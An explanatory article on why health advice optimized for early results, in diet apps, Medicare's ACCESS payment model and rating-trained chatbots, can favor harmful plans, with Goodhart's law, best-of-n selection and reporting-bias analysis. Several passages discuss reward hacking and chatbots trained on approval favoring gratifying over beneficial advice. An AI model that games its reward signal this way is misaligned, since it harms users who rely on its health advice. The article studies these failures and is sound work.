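# Why outcome-optimized health recommendations can reward harmful short-term success

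## What does it mean to optimize health advice for results?

A system that optimizes health advice for results chooses what to recommend based on how earlier advice turned out. The system may be a diet app, a chatbot, or a payment scheme that gives clinics a reason to favor one treatment over another. Learning from results is often sensible, but the system has to choose today's advice using the information it already has, and that information can make a diet or treatment look good early on even if it does damage later.

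Suppose a diet app picks one of three plans for a new user who wants to lose weight. The harshest plan allows only a few hundred kilocalories a day. Eight weeks later, the app displays the question "Did it work?", which the user can answer yes or no, or ignore. The app adds any answer to the plan's record and recalculates each plan's share of yeses. If the harsh plan has the highest share, the app recommends it more often to the next users, whose answers update the record in turn.

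The app can come to favor the harsh plan even if nobody at the company thinks it is a good idea or knows this is happening. The app recommends a plan, waits, collects users' answers, and updates its recommendations based on those answers alone. If a user regains all the weight in month nine or later falls ill, the recommendations don't change, because the app stopped asking in week eight.

The yes-or-no answer is the app's *outcome signal*, the information about results that a system uses to decide which advice to give more often. Here the signal is *self-reported success*, a user's statement that the advice worked. Its *time horizon*, the time between the advice and the result, is eight weeks. Since the app is presumably meant to improve health, the answer is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Medical researchers call one kind of proxy a *surrogate endpoint*,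 a measure such as a laboratory value (cholesterol, for example) or a scan that they use in place of how patients feel, function or survive.

*Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that automates loops like this. The program tries an action, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. For the diet app, a yes might be worth 1 and a no 0. Engineers can train a language model the same way, with written answers in place of diet plans. Training also reinforces actions that raise the reward without improving anyone's health. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it can happen without any bad intent.

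### Four things a system can learn from

The quickest signal is approval. Someone rates the advice, or prefers it to another answer, before anyone has followed it. A user's report of success takes some weeks to arrive. A measurement such as weight or blood pressure takes about as long but depends less on mood and memory. The user presumably wanted long-term health, with fewer illnesses and a longer life, but that outcome is years away.

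Developers rarely get to train on long-term health, mostly for practical reasons. A ten-year follow-up is expensive and the app may not exist when it ends, whereas an app can collect thousands of ratings in a day for almost no money. Quick signals such as ratings also capture how advice suits a particular user, which a clinical trial's average does not. For example, users know when they cannot bear to follow a diet, which makes it a bad diet for them.

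Optimizing advice for long-term results is also technically difficult. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models and well-being, describes the difficulty as a problem of assigning credit. As the time horizon grows, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training relies more on whatever signal is plentiful. A heart attack at 61 comes after tens of thousands of meals and any amount of advice, so it is hard to tell which piece of advice should lose points for it.

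The convenient signals are therefore imperfect substitutes for the one that matters, for three reasons. First, they are collected too early. Eight weeks is long enough to lose weight but too short to find out whether it stays off. Second, they miss some harms, since a bathroom scale cannot distinguish lost muscle from lost fat. Third, some people never report their results. Someone who felt faint in week three and deleted the app will not be able to answer "no" in week eight. If people with bad results are more likely to stop responding than people with good ones, the record has *reporting bias*.

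Quick signals can still be useful. If the plan that does best at eight weeks also does best at ten years, the app can learn from the eight-week results without leaving anyone worse off. Gaps between early results and long-term health do harm only when they favor some plans over others, and their effect on which plan is selected can be calculated.

### Where results are already the target

Real products come close to the imagined app. RP Strength's undated post *Insight from 10,000 Weight Loss Diets* covers more than 10,000 diets, each lasting 6 to 12 weeks, by users of the company's diet app. The app draws up a food plan and each week suggests a change, or none, based on the user's recorded weight. To find out which diets worked, the company multiplied the average weight loss on a completed diet by the chance of completing it. Suppose people who finish a strict plan lose an average of 6 kg,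 but only half of users finish. That plan would score 3. A milder plan with an average loss of 4 kg and 80% of users finishing would score 3.2 and rank higher.

By that score, moderate diets did best. Many users choose the fastest pace the app allows, 1% of body weight a week, but the six-week diets seemed to go best at 0.6 to 0.8%, and the twelve-week diets at 0.4 to 0.6%. A results target does not automatically favor the extreme, then, at least when the score charges a plan for the people who quit. The company also noticed that users who accepted the software's suggestions lost more, and it wondered whether it was looking only at survivors. It checked, and those users were also likelier to finish. (Motivated people may simply do both.)

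The score leaves out everything after the last week, so a user who regains the weight by the following spring counts as much as one who keeps it off. RP Strength suggests that two six-week diets might work better than one twelve-week diet, but it bases this on completion rates and gives no figures for anyone's weight a year later.

A much bigger experiment is under way in Medicare, the US public health insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. On July 5, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched a ten-year voluntary test called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). It pays organizations for the care of people with chronic conditions, much of it delivered through technology such as apps, wearables and video visits. Medicare traditionally pays for each service, but ACCESS pays a fixed yearly amount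 per patient, and CMS withholds half of its share until a 12-month "care period" ends.

How much of the withheld half an organization receives depends mainly on results. Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027, an organization can earn full payment if at least half of its patients meet all their required targets. Below that threshold, payment shrinks in proportion. In an example from CMS's *Request for Applications*, an organization with 40% of patients on target earns 40/50, or 80%, of the full amount, and poor results can never reduce its payment by more than half. The targets for pain, depression and anxiety below come from CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026).

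| Track | Conditions | Main targets | First-year payment per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or two of: abnormal blood fats, excess weight, prediabetes | Systolic pressure below 130 or down by 15 mm Hg; weight down 5%, or body mass index under 30 with no more than 5% gain; cholesterol and blood sugar targets where relevant | $360 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease, disease of the arteries | Same pressure and weight targets; for diabetes, long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) below 7.5% or down by one percentage point | $420 |
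| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain | A set gain on a questionnaire about pain or function, such as 8 points out of 100 for the lower back | $180 |
| Behavioral health | Depression, anxiety | For patients who start at 10 or above, a fall of 5 points on a depression questionnaire or 4 on an anxiety one | $180 |

These measures are proxies, several of them surrogate endpoints, and CMS has clearly considered how they can mislead. Patients who drop out or can't be reached still count in the denominator, so an organization cannot improve its success rate by losing touch with the people it failed. Blood pressure readings must be transmitted by a validated cuff and cannot be typed in. The rules for weight are looser, and patients may report it from a home scale.

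The time horizon is a year, which is much better than eight weeks, but success can be decided earlier. The *Request for Applications* required final results near the end of the care period, even for patients who had met their targets sooner, to check that the gains had lasted. The later targets document lets organizations submit final results up to 90 days early in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks and up to 180 days early for pain and mental health. If the patient then gets worse, the result still counts as a success. A depression score from about the sixth month can therefore determine the result for the year, though the organization must keep providing care to collect the remaining payments, and CMS continues to monitor the later values.

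Each new care period also starts from a new baseline. In principle, a patient who is still obese could lose 5% of body weight, regain it, lose it again, and count as a success both times. Organizations may not let this happen, since the quarterly weights that CMS collects would show the pattern.

CMS relies on rules outside the score to address harms that the targets miss. It excludes people with active eating disorders from the tracks with a weight target, requires a physician to be responsible for the quality of care, and can remove organizations that persistently overtreat. Rules like these are *constraints*, which are limits that advice must satisfy however well it scores.

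At the end of treatment for pain, depression or anxiety, ACCESS patients answer one question about whether they are better, worse or unchanged. The organization must submit the answer, but its payment does not depend on what the patient said. CMS uses the answers to check whether patients notice a given change in a questionnaire score, such as a 5-point fall. Using self-reported success to calibrate the target, rather than as the target itself, seems sensible.

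The program is growing before anyone knows how well it works. Payerchin (2026), in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*, reported that CMS had accepted 160 organizations for the launch, including virtual clinics, app developers and wearable makers, and that private insurers covering 165 million Americans had pledged to adopt similar payment. Four more tracks, for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco, will open in spring 2027, according to Vaidya (2026) in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*. By late November 2026, Medicare patients were getting letters about the program, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026). Under the reporting rules, no final results can arrive before January 2027. A fair test may follow, because CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked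 Questions* provides for randomly assigning a small share of applicants to a control group that keeps ordinary Medicare care.

### What chatbots learn from

General chatbots are less directly tied to health outcomes than either the diet app or ACCESS. Developers train most of them on ratings of answers, not on users' later health. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare candidate answers and mark the one they prefer, and training makes answers like it more likely. Suppose someone asks how to lose ten pounds before a wedding. One answer offers a cheerful ten-day plan, and another asks about medical history and suggests going slower. The rater picks one without learning how the diet affected anyone who followed it. Anderson and colleagues note that companies rarely observe whether a conversation helped with the user's underlying problem. Finding out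 whether such training produces harmful advice in practice requires experiments on trained models.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that the neglect of long-term welfare is systematic. Alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, relies on ratings, comparisons and other signs of immediate satisfaction. That is safe only if what people like in the moment is a reliable guide to what benefits them over time. Because people often prefer immediate satisfaction, training on their preferences risks favoring quick gratification over lasting welfare. The researchers call this problem "alignment myopia" and trace it through thinking skills, relationships, emotional life and people's sense of control over their lives. In one study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI for a year were more productive at first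 but gradually lost some of their expertise.

This is a position paper, not an experiment, and it builds its case on other people's findings. Many of those findings concern the effects of using AI, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from the training signal. Denton and colleagues themselves say that training is not the only cause. Some of their evidence also points the other way, since AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate circle of friends. The paper says little about diet or physical illness, but its premise applies fairly easily to health advice, because a rating given at the end of a conversation cannot reflect what happens over the following year.

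In another position paper, Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer at least one mode, chosen by the user, that aims at long-term well-being instead of approval at the next turn. A user could ask for a "coach" that pushes back, as long as it gives its reasons and the user can overrule it. The reward would draw on delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward the user's own goals. This would lengthen the time horizon, but regret three months later is still self-reported, and the people who return to report it are unlikely to be a random sample.

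## How can picking the most successful advice pick out harmful advice?

An app can measure early success without error and still recommend the more harmful plan, if the plan with better early results also causes more of a harm that those results don't include.

### Two invented plans

Suppose diet plan A is moderate, plan B is severe, and every user truthfully answers "Did it work?" at eight weeks. The figures are invented.

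| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who say at eight weeks that it worked | 40% | 60% |
| Users still at a lower weight after two years | 20% | 20% |
| Users who suffer a serious harm within two years | 0.2% | 2% |
| Average value per user | 0.20 − (20 × 0.002) = 0.16 | 0.20 − (20 × 0.02) = −0.20 |

The bottom row depends on a judgment about how bad a serious harm is. Here, keeping the weight off for two years counts as 1 and a serious harm as −20. By that measure, plan A does some good on average, and plan B does more harm than good. The app has only the top row, so it recommends B.

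The penalty of −20 is arbitrary, but A beats B with any penalty, because both plans keep the same share of users at a lower weight and B harms ten times as many. The size of the penalty only matters for whether B is worse than no plan, which it is if one serious harm outweighs ten lasting successes.

Even a million more answers would not correct the mistake, because they would only confirm that B's 60% rate of yeses is higher than the other plan's 40%. Once 100 users have tried each plan, B is almost certain to be ahead on yeses. Of B's 100 users, about two will suffer a serious harm during the two years, and there is a 13% chance that none will. The app therefore settles on B long before anyone could notice the difference in harm.

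The delay is only part of the problem. Even if every harm occurred within eight weeks and every harmed user answered no, B's success rate would fall by at most two percentage points, to 58%. B would still win easily, because a plain success rate counts a hospital stay the same as a mild disappointment.

Nobody has to intend any of this. The app needs no information about who its users are or what would persuade them, because it only compares two percentages. Reporting bias could make B's record look even better, but the example works without it.

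### Searching through many plans

A real system may compare hundreds of plans that differ in calorie limits, fasting hours and wording. Whether comparing more plans leads to better advice depends on how the plans' early scores relate to their long-run value.

There is a simple formula for the case where the two are *jointly normal*. Roughly, this means that each follows a bell curve and that a straight line with random scatter connects them. Measure both in standard deviations from the average plan, and let *r* be the correlation between them, which runs from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (exact opposites). If the system compares *n* plans and picks the one with the highest early score, then on average:

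*long-run value of the winner = r × expected maximum of n standard normal draws*

A standard normal draw is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) gives a more general version of the result and credits it to David and Galambos. When early score and long-run value are jointly normal, a plan's long-run value equals *r* times its early score plus a remainder independent of that score. Picking the top scorer leaves the remainder's average at zero, so that plan's long-run value is, on average, *r* times its early score.

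The average top score grows with the number of plans. The values below for 10 and 100 plans come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the value for 1,000 comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

| Plans compared | Winner's average early score | Winner's average long-run value if *r* = −0.3 | The same if *r* = +0.3 |
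|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.97 | 0.97 |

Zero in the last two columns is the value of an average plan, which is also what the system would get on average by picking at random. If plans with better early results tend to have slightly worse long-run value, searching more plans lowers the winner's long-run value while making its early results look better. These are averages. With 1,000 plans and *r* = −0.3, the winner still has better long-run value than the average plan about one time in six. Whether a below-average plan is harmful depends on how good the average plan is.

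If short-term and long-term results are positively correlated, picking the plan with the best short-term score helps, though less than the score suggests. At *r* = 0.3, the top scorer out of 1,000 plans averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in the short term but only 0.97 above it in the long term. It is also unlikely to be the best plan in the long term. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the correlation must be about 0.78 for the top scorer out of 10 to have an even chance of also being the best on the second measure, and 0.91 for the top scorer out of 100.

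How often early health results correlate negatively with later ones is an empirical question. Designers presumably try to avoid such signals, and usually choose a measure because it seems to track what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking. A signal counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behavior, and reward hacking occurs when a system that optimizes the proxy does worse on the true goal than the ordinary behavior did. Following a signal that correlated negatively with the true goal from the start therefore doesn't count as reward hacking.

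### Why a positive correlation is not enough

Suppose plans differ only in severity, *d*. Early success rises in proportion to *d*, so the harshest plan always has the best eight-week results. Long-run value is *d* − *d*²/2, where the first term is a benefit that grows steadily with severity and the second is a harm that starts small but grows faster as severity increases.

As severity *d* increases, long-run value changes at a rate of 1 − *d*. Up to *d* = 1, harsher plans are better both at eight weeks and in the long run. Beyond that point, early success keeps rising, but long-run value falls from its peak of 0.5 to zero at *d* = 2 and −1.5 at *d* = 3.

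Suppose an app has 100 plans. Ninety-nine are spaced evenly between *d* = 0 and *d* = 1, and across those the correlation between early success and long-run value is about 0.97, so the eight-week answer looks like an excellent proxy. The hundredth plan has *d* = 2.5. Including it lowers the correlation to about 0.37, which is still positive. But the app recommends the hundredth plan because it has the best early results, and that plan's long-run value is −0.63.

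The best-of-*n* formula predicts a winner about 0.9 standard deviations better than average, but the actual winner is more than 5 standard deviations worse. The formula fails because it assumes that the relationship between measured success and actual benefit stays linear up to the highest scores, which isn't true here.

A correlation describes the whole set of plans, but the system uses only the highest-scoring one. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same procedure in language models, where a program scores a set of candidate answers and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With 64 candidates, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A fault confined to that top 1% barely changes any overall measure of accuracy, but it can determine which answers users see.

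Gui and colleagues also show that selection can go wrong without any bend in the long-run relation, if the worst options have the most erratic scores. Suppose severe diets produce excellent eight-week results in some groups of users and very poor ones in others, while moderate diets produce steady results in every group. In a large enough pool of trials, the highest score will probably belong to a severe diet, even if severe diets do worse on average. In one of the paper's simulations of this kind, selection did worse than picking at random. In another case where selection failed, a standard measure of how well the score ordered the candidates was still 0.83.

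Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar failure in a medical simulation. Their program monitored blood glucose in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and set their insulin doses. The true reward measured patients' health, but the proxy put more weight on saving money on insulin. Under a baseline treatment policy, the two rewards rose and fell together. When the program optimized the proxy, the true reward fell from about −73,000 under the baseline to −599,000 (higher is better). When it optimized the same proxy with a penalty for straying from the patient states and doses typical of the baseline, the true reward was about −48,000, better than the baseline. The experiment shows that a useful signal can become dangerous when a program optimizes it far enough, but it provides no evidence about diets because the proxy was low cost rather than early success.

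*Goldilocks' Law*, a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), states that under the paper's assumptions, an imperfect proxy can still improve results if the system's capabilities are limited enough. In the severity example, an app that could only find plans up to *d* = 1 would do well by optimizing for early success.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists call this family of problems *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

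*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures the law covers into four forms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The gap between 3.24 and 0.97 in the table is an example of *regressional* Goodhart. Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raised the score, including luck. If 100 plans all truly succeed half the time and 20 people try each one, the best-looking plan will show a success rate of about 77%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, since a statistician can use Bayes' rule to discount high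 scores. On its own, it makes advice work less well than its score suggested, but it doesn't make the advice harmful.

The severity curve is an example of *extremal* Goodhart, in which the relation between score and goal holds in the range where people observed it, but selection moves the system outside that range. This can happen because the model is too simple. At *d* = 0.2 the benefit is 0.2 and the harm only 0.02, so an analyst with data on mild plans could ignore the harm and fit a straight line with little error. At *d* = 2 the harm is as large as the benefit. It can also happen because the relation itself changes at some threshold. A diet might be safe down to a certain daily intake and dangerous below it, and nobody could locate that threshold using only data from above it.

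*Causal* Goodhart occurs when trying to improve a measure breaks its link with the goal. Suppose good habits both lower people's weight and improve their health. Weight then tracks health among people who get no advice. An app that tells users to drink less water before weighing themselves lowers their recorded weight but doesn't change their habits or health. Some drugs have even improved a test result while harming the patient.

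*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone else with different aims, such as a company that sells a diet plan and coaches its customers to answer yes. The other three forms can occur even when nobody is working against the app's purpose.

A steady negative correlation, as in the *r* = −0.3 column, fits none of these descriptions well, because no relationship collapses. The designers chose a signal that tends to fall as the outcome they want rises.

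### When early success is a safe guide

Harm isn't inevitable. According to Khalaf and colleagues, as selection gets stronger, true quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which one occurs depends on how the score and the goal are related, especially among the highest scores.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) describe a case they call "benign" Goodhart. When the goal and the measurement error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, pushing the score higher keeps improving the goal without limit, even though the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers shrinks toward zero. But if the error is heavy-tailed, so that it occasionally takes huge values, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error. In one example they construct, large errors occur with low values of the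 goal, and selecting for high scores drives the goal to its minimum.

Real data give some support to the optimistic view. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and learned scoring models, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, code and following instructions. Failures at the top of the score range were rare and all in code generation, which is a reason to doubt that stronger selection always backfires. But a program can check answers to these tasks right away, so the results cannot show how often high early scores come with delayed harm.

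Picking the most successful health advice works best when early success itself causes lasting health, but even then the lasting benefit has to outweigh any extra harm. In the two-plan example, early success made no lasting difference, since both plans ended with 20% of users at a lower weight. Even if every early success lasted, the app would be wrong to recommend B, because B's harms are so common that it would be worth only 0.20 per user, compared with 0.36 for A. If every early success lasted and B harmed only 0.5% of users, B would be worth 0.50 and the app would be right to recommend it.

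Early results are also safer to use when harms appear early and the app counts them roughly as much as they matter. If every harm in the example appeared by week eight and the app subtracted a penalty for each, A would overtake B once the penalty exceeded the value of about 11 successes. If the app only recorded the harmed users as failures, B would stay well ahead.

Finally, the argument has little force when all the available options are mild. If no plan goes beyond *d* = 1, the plan with the best early results is also the best in the long run, so searching harder does no harm. The diet app whose users could lose at most 1% of their body weight a week had a limit of this kind, though whether that limit is low enough is a medical question. Adding a single plan at *d* = 2.5 later would remove this protection, even if the app's code stayed the same.

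## Whose successes get reported?

In the two-plan example, every user answered truthfully. Real users can ignore the app's question, so reporting bias can favor a plan that doesn't even have the best early results.

Suppose 1,000 people try each of two new plans. The figures are again invented.

| | Moderate plan | Harsh plan |
|---|---|---|
| Users who succeed | 400 | 300 |
| Successes reported | 200 (half) | 150 (half) |
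| Users who fail | 600 | 700 |
| Failures reported | 60 (10%) | 35 (5%) |
| Favorable share of reports | 200/260 = 77% | 150/185 = 81% |

The app has only the bottom row, so it recommends the harsh plan, which works for fewer people. Nobody lied to it. The calculation is easier to follow with odds, meaning the number of successes per failure:

*odds in the reports = true odds × (reporting rate of successes ÷ reporting rate of failures)*

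On the moderate plan, successful users are five times as likely to report as unsuccessful ones, which turns true odds of success of 0.67 into reported odds of 3.33. On the harsh plan, they are ten times as likely, which turns 0.43 into 4.29. If the ratio were the same for both plans, both would look too good, but the moderate plan would stay ahead. With the other figures fixed, the harsh plan looks better than the moderate one when fewer than about 6.4% of its unsuccessful users report.

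### Diet reviews and diet trials

Bloodletting lasted for centuries although it harmed patients. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, proposed that such treatments survive partly because people who do well are more inclined to talk about it than people who do poorly. To test this, they collected 1,359 Amazon reviews of the book behind the Atkins diet, a low-carbohydrate plan. They compared the 587 reviews that included both a weight change and a length of time with three clinical trials in which participants received the same book.

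After six months, trial participants had lost about 7 kg on average, while reviewers reported losing about 25 kg. By twelve months, trial participants had regained about 2 kg, and reviewers reported an average loss of about 20 kg. In one trial whose team shared individual results, 27% of Atkins participants (19 of 71) had lost 10 kg or more at six months, compared with 93% of reviewers (64 of 69).

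The researchers found a similar gap in 552 reviews of four herbal or vitamin products for women trying to conceive, none of which has strong evidence behind it. Among reviewers who had used a product for about one menstrual cycle, 53% reported a pregnancy, while 38% of women in a German study of couples trying to conceive became pregnant in the first cycle. The figures were 43% and 30% for the second cycle, and 37% and 26% for the third, where the difference could be due to chance. The German women should have done better, because the study taught them to time intercourse and excluded couples with fertility problems, while many of the reviewers had already been trying for a year.

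De Barra (2017) repeated the comparison using conventional products in *Reporting Bias Inflates the Reputation of Medical Treatments*, because people may be embarrassed to admit that an unorthodox remedy failed. Total cholesterol fell by about 14 mg/dl in trials of Benecol, a cholesterol-lowering product, but by 45 mg/dl among Amazon reviewers who gave figures. For CholestOff, a similar product, it fell by about 13 mg/dl in trials and 30 mg/dl among reviewers. Reviewers of the weight-loss drug orlistat reported losing about twice as much as trial patients, 31 pounds against 15.5, according to The Herald. Across the three products, the gap between reviews and trials was three to six times the product's effect compared with a control group.

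In three online experiments, de Barra and colleagues tested whether distorted reviews affect people's choices. They showed participants three reviews of each of two diet books and asked which diet they would start. One book had ordinary Amazon reviews, averaging 4.4 stars. For the other, the researchers picked reviews averaging 3.5 stars, in line with how satisfied dieters were in a long-term study, and edited the weight figures to match trial results. Participants strongly preferred the diet with the ordinary reviews. They still did when the two sets differed only in how positive they were, but they had no detectable preference when only the weight figures differed. An app that used star ratings instead of weight figures would therefore keep the part of the distortion that influenced participants.

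The participants were only imagining a diet, and the researchers suspect real dieters might pay more attention to weight. Real dieters seem to expect large losses. In an older study the researchers cite, people about to start a 48-week diet called a loss of roughly 25 kg "acceptable", close to the reviewers' average. Nearly half failed to reach even the weight they had said would disappoint them.

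### Other explanations for the gap

Companies do buy fake reviews, but de Barra and colleagues doubted that fakes explain their results. They reasoned that a seller would buy them in bursts, for example when a new edition came out. They split the Atkins reviews into ten groups by date, from 1996 to 2012, and compared each reviewer's weight loss with what the trial data predicted for the same length of time. The average reported loss in every group exceeded the prediction by at least 6.1 kg. For the later study, de Barra ran a fake-review detector, which rated 90 to 100% of the reviews as reliable. Neither check rules out a steady supply of fakes. Both sets of reviews predate language models that can write plausible fakes in bulk.

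Reviewers could also have misreported their weight, or described their best week and left out the regain. Leaving out the regain probably doesn't fully explain the gap between reviews and trials, because even trial participants' greatest losses at any weighing averaged only 8.3 kg, well below what reviewers reported from two months on. Some reviewers probably exaggerated their weight loss, but mistakes are less likely in reports of pregnancy.

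Two other effects make almost any treatment look good. People tend to start treatment when a measurement is unusually bad, and it would often have improved anyway (*regression to the mean*). They may also improve because they expect to (the *placebo response*). Neither explains much of the gap here, because both studies used before-and-after changes from the trials, which include the same two effects. But an app with no untreated comparison group can't subtract these effects, and they may differ between plans. If people turn to the harsh plan when they are at their heaviest, it will get more credit for weight they would have lost anyway.

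The objection that reviewers and trial participants are different kinds of people is harder to dismiss. The trial with individual results enrolled overweight and obese premenopausal women and assigned them to Atkins at random. The reviewers had chosen the diet, and some may have been heavier at the start. But the trial participants met a dietitian every week for eight weeks, and the three trials had broadly similar average results in different populations. Published trials can also make a treatment look better than it is, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing ones, as de Barra and Science News' *Online reviews can make over-the-counter drugs look way too effective* both point out. That would make the true gap larger. Differences between the two groups are probably too small to explain an 18 kg gap, but they do make its exact size unreliable.

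### People who quit, and people who die

Only people who stayed on a diet for six months can write a six-month review of it, but a trial may still record the weight of people who quit in week three. Part of the Atkins gap could therefore come from comparing people who kept going with everyone who started, and only the rest from who chose to write a review.

The data fit a mixture of the two explanations. The gap was already about one standard deviation at two months, when fewer people would have quit. It grew to about 1.5 at six months, as it would if unsuccessful dieters kept leaving, and was 1.1 at twelve. Developers who want to correct their app's record would need to know which cause is responsible, because they could ask quitters how the diet went when they cancel, but people who are still dieting and don't want to talk about it are harder to reach.

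Quitting does seem to depend on results. *Learning to be Proficient?* studies how people choose among weight-loss programs in an online community. *Online Supplement to Learning to be Proficient?*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, reports that users who had recently lost weight or held it steady were somewhat more likely to take part the next time. Adding longer-term information, such as a user's total weight loss so far, hardly improved the prediction. So the people who remain to answer an eight-week question are disproportionately those who have recently done well.

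A developer can also introduce the same bias by choosing to count only people who finish. *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (Dove, Balestra and colleagues, 2020) asked 1,589 people to choose between two kinds of advice. In one version, only 15% of users would follow the demanding advice, but those who did would have a 90% chance of success. For the easier advice, 90% would follow it and have a 15% chance. Either way, 13.5% of all users would follow the advice and succeed. Participants consistently preferred the demanding advice, though the strength of the preference varied between health, running, investing and driving. That choice is sensible for someone who is sure to follow the advice, but a system that ranks advice by the success of those who follow it would rate the demanding advice six times as high. RP Strength's score avoided this because it also counted how many users finished.

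Patients who die can't report that a treatment failed. Suppose that without treatment, 70 of 100 patients recover and 30 stay ill. Bleeding all 100 helps nobody and kills 20 of the 30. Of the 80 survivors, 70 are well, so a doctor who counts only survivors sees a recovery rate of about 88% instead of 70%. De Barra and colleagues suggest that bloodletting may have gained some of its reputation this way, since it was most dangerous to people who were already frail.

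### When a strictly worse treatment looks better

In the opening example, the order flipped because people who failed on the harsh plan reported their results less often than people who failed on the moderate one. De Barra and colleagues show mathematically that the order can flip even if people follow the same reporting habits for every treatment, as long as some bad outcomes are worse than others.

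Let *x* be how good an outcome is, *d*(*x*) how common that outcome is among a treatment's users, and *f*(*x*) the chance that someone with that outcome reports it. Then:

*average reported outcome = ∫ x·d(x)·f(x) dx ÷ ∫ d(x)·f(x) dx*

The numerator adds up the outcomes, each weighted by how common it is and how often people report it. The denominator is the share of users who report. If everyone were equally likely to report, *f* would cancel and leave the true average.

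The researchers assume that better outcomes are always more likely to be reported, with the probability of a report, *f*, rising from nearly 0 for the worst outcomes to nearly 1 for the best. They also assume that everyone who reports is honest, and that a person choosing a treatment hears an unlimited number of reports and picks the treatment with the best average. One treatment is strictly worse than another if it never gives a higher chance of beating any given outcome, and gives a lower chance for some outcomes. The researchers prove that for any treatment whose results vary, some possible treatment is strictly worse but has a better average reported outcome under some reporting pattern of this kind.

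A treatment's average reported result can rise when some dissatisfied users do even worse. Each of their reports would pull the average down further, but fewer of them report. The average rises if the drop in reporting outweighs the worse results. For example, if their results are now twice as far below the original reported average, the average rises when their chance of reporting falls by more than half. In the researchers' illustration, three quarters of the reports on the better treatment describe improvement and a quarter describe no change. Every report on the poorer treatment describes improvement, because the people it harmed don't report.

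The theorem shows that such a treatment is possible, not that real ones are common. The best real candidate for a reversal is weak. Compared with control groups, CholestOff lowered cholesterol slightly more than Benecol (0.52 against 0.41 standard deviations), but reviewers reported much larger falls with Benecol. However, Benecol was slightly ahead in the trials when measured by before-and-after change, so it isn't clear that the reviews had the order wrong. Reviewers exaggerated Benecol's effect more than CholestOff's, though the statistical evidence for that was modest. De Barra found no such difference in exaggeration between Atkins and orlistat.

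Reviews can still rank treatments well if they exaggerate all of them about equally. Adusumalli, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of Web-Based Consumer Reviews as a Resource for Drug Performance*, examined 103,411 drug reviews from the health website WebMD. They identified pairs of drugs for the same condition whose ratings differed by at least half a point out of five, and found published comparisons for 77 pairs. The published evidence favored the higher-rated drug in 48 of those pairs (62%), which is better than chance but a poor basis for choosing a medicine.

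The disagreements went in both directions. In seven pairs, the lower-rated drug carried the US Food and Drug Administration's strictest safety warning and the other did not. One of these lower-rated drugs was pioglitazone, a diabetes drug whose warning concerns heart failure. About 10% of its reviewers mentioned heart problems, compared with 3% for other diabetes drugs, so users can report a serious harm when they feel it and connect it with the drug. In another five pairs, the higher-rated drug was the addictive one, and its users may well have felt better after each dose.

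### Treatments that spread because they don't work

A useless treatment can spread even if nobody is more talkative about good results. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, model sick people who copy treatments they see others using, without judging whether they work. The less a treatment helps, the sooner its users give it up. In the simplest case, people use the treatment in view of others only while they are ill, and they fall ill once. The average number of people who copy each user is then:

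*new users = new users per year of illness ÷ (recovery rate + quitting rate + death rate)*

Suppose a sick user attracts 12 new users a year, the figure Tanaka and colleagues chose. If an illness lasts two months and nobody dies or quits the remedy, a useless remedy gains two new users for each existing one. A remedy that halves the illness gains only one, because its users recover and stop showing it to others. But if people quit the useless remedy at the same rate as they recover, they also use it for only a month on average, and the two remedies spread equally well.

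Useless remedies spread best when people keep using them and would recover anyway. Effective remedies do better when recovered users keep recommending them, or when the illness returns and people see the remedy used again. But for a recurring illness, a remedy that also prevents relapses spreads less easily than one that only ends each bout. A diet that takes weight off without keeping it off would be an example of the second kind, though the researchers did not model diets.

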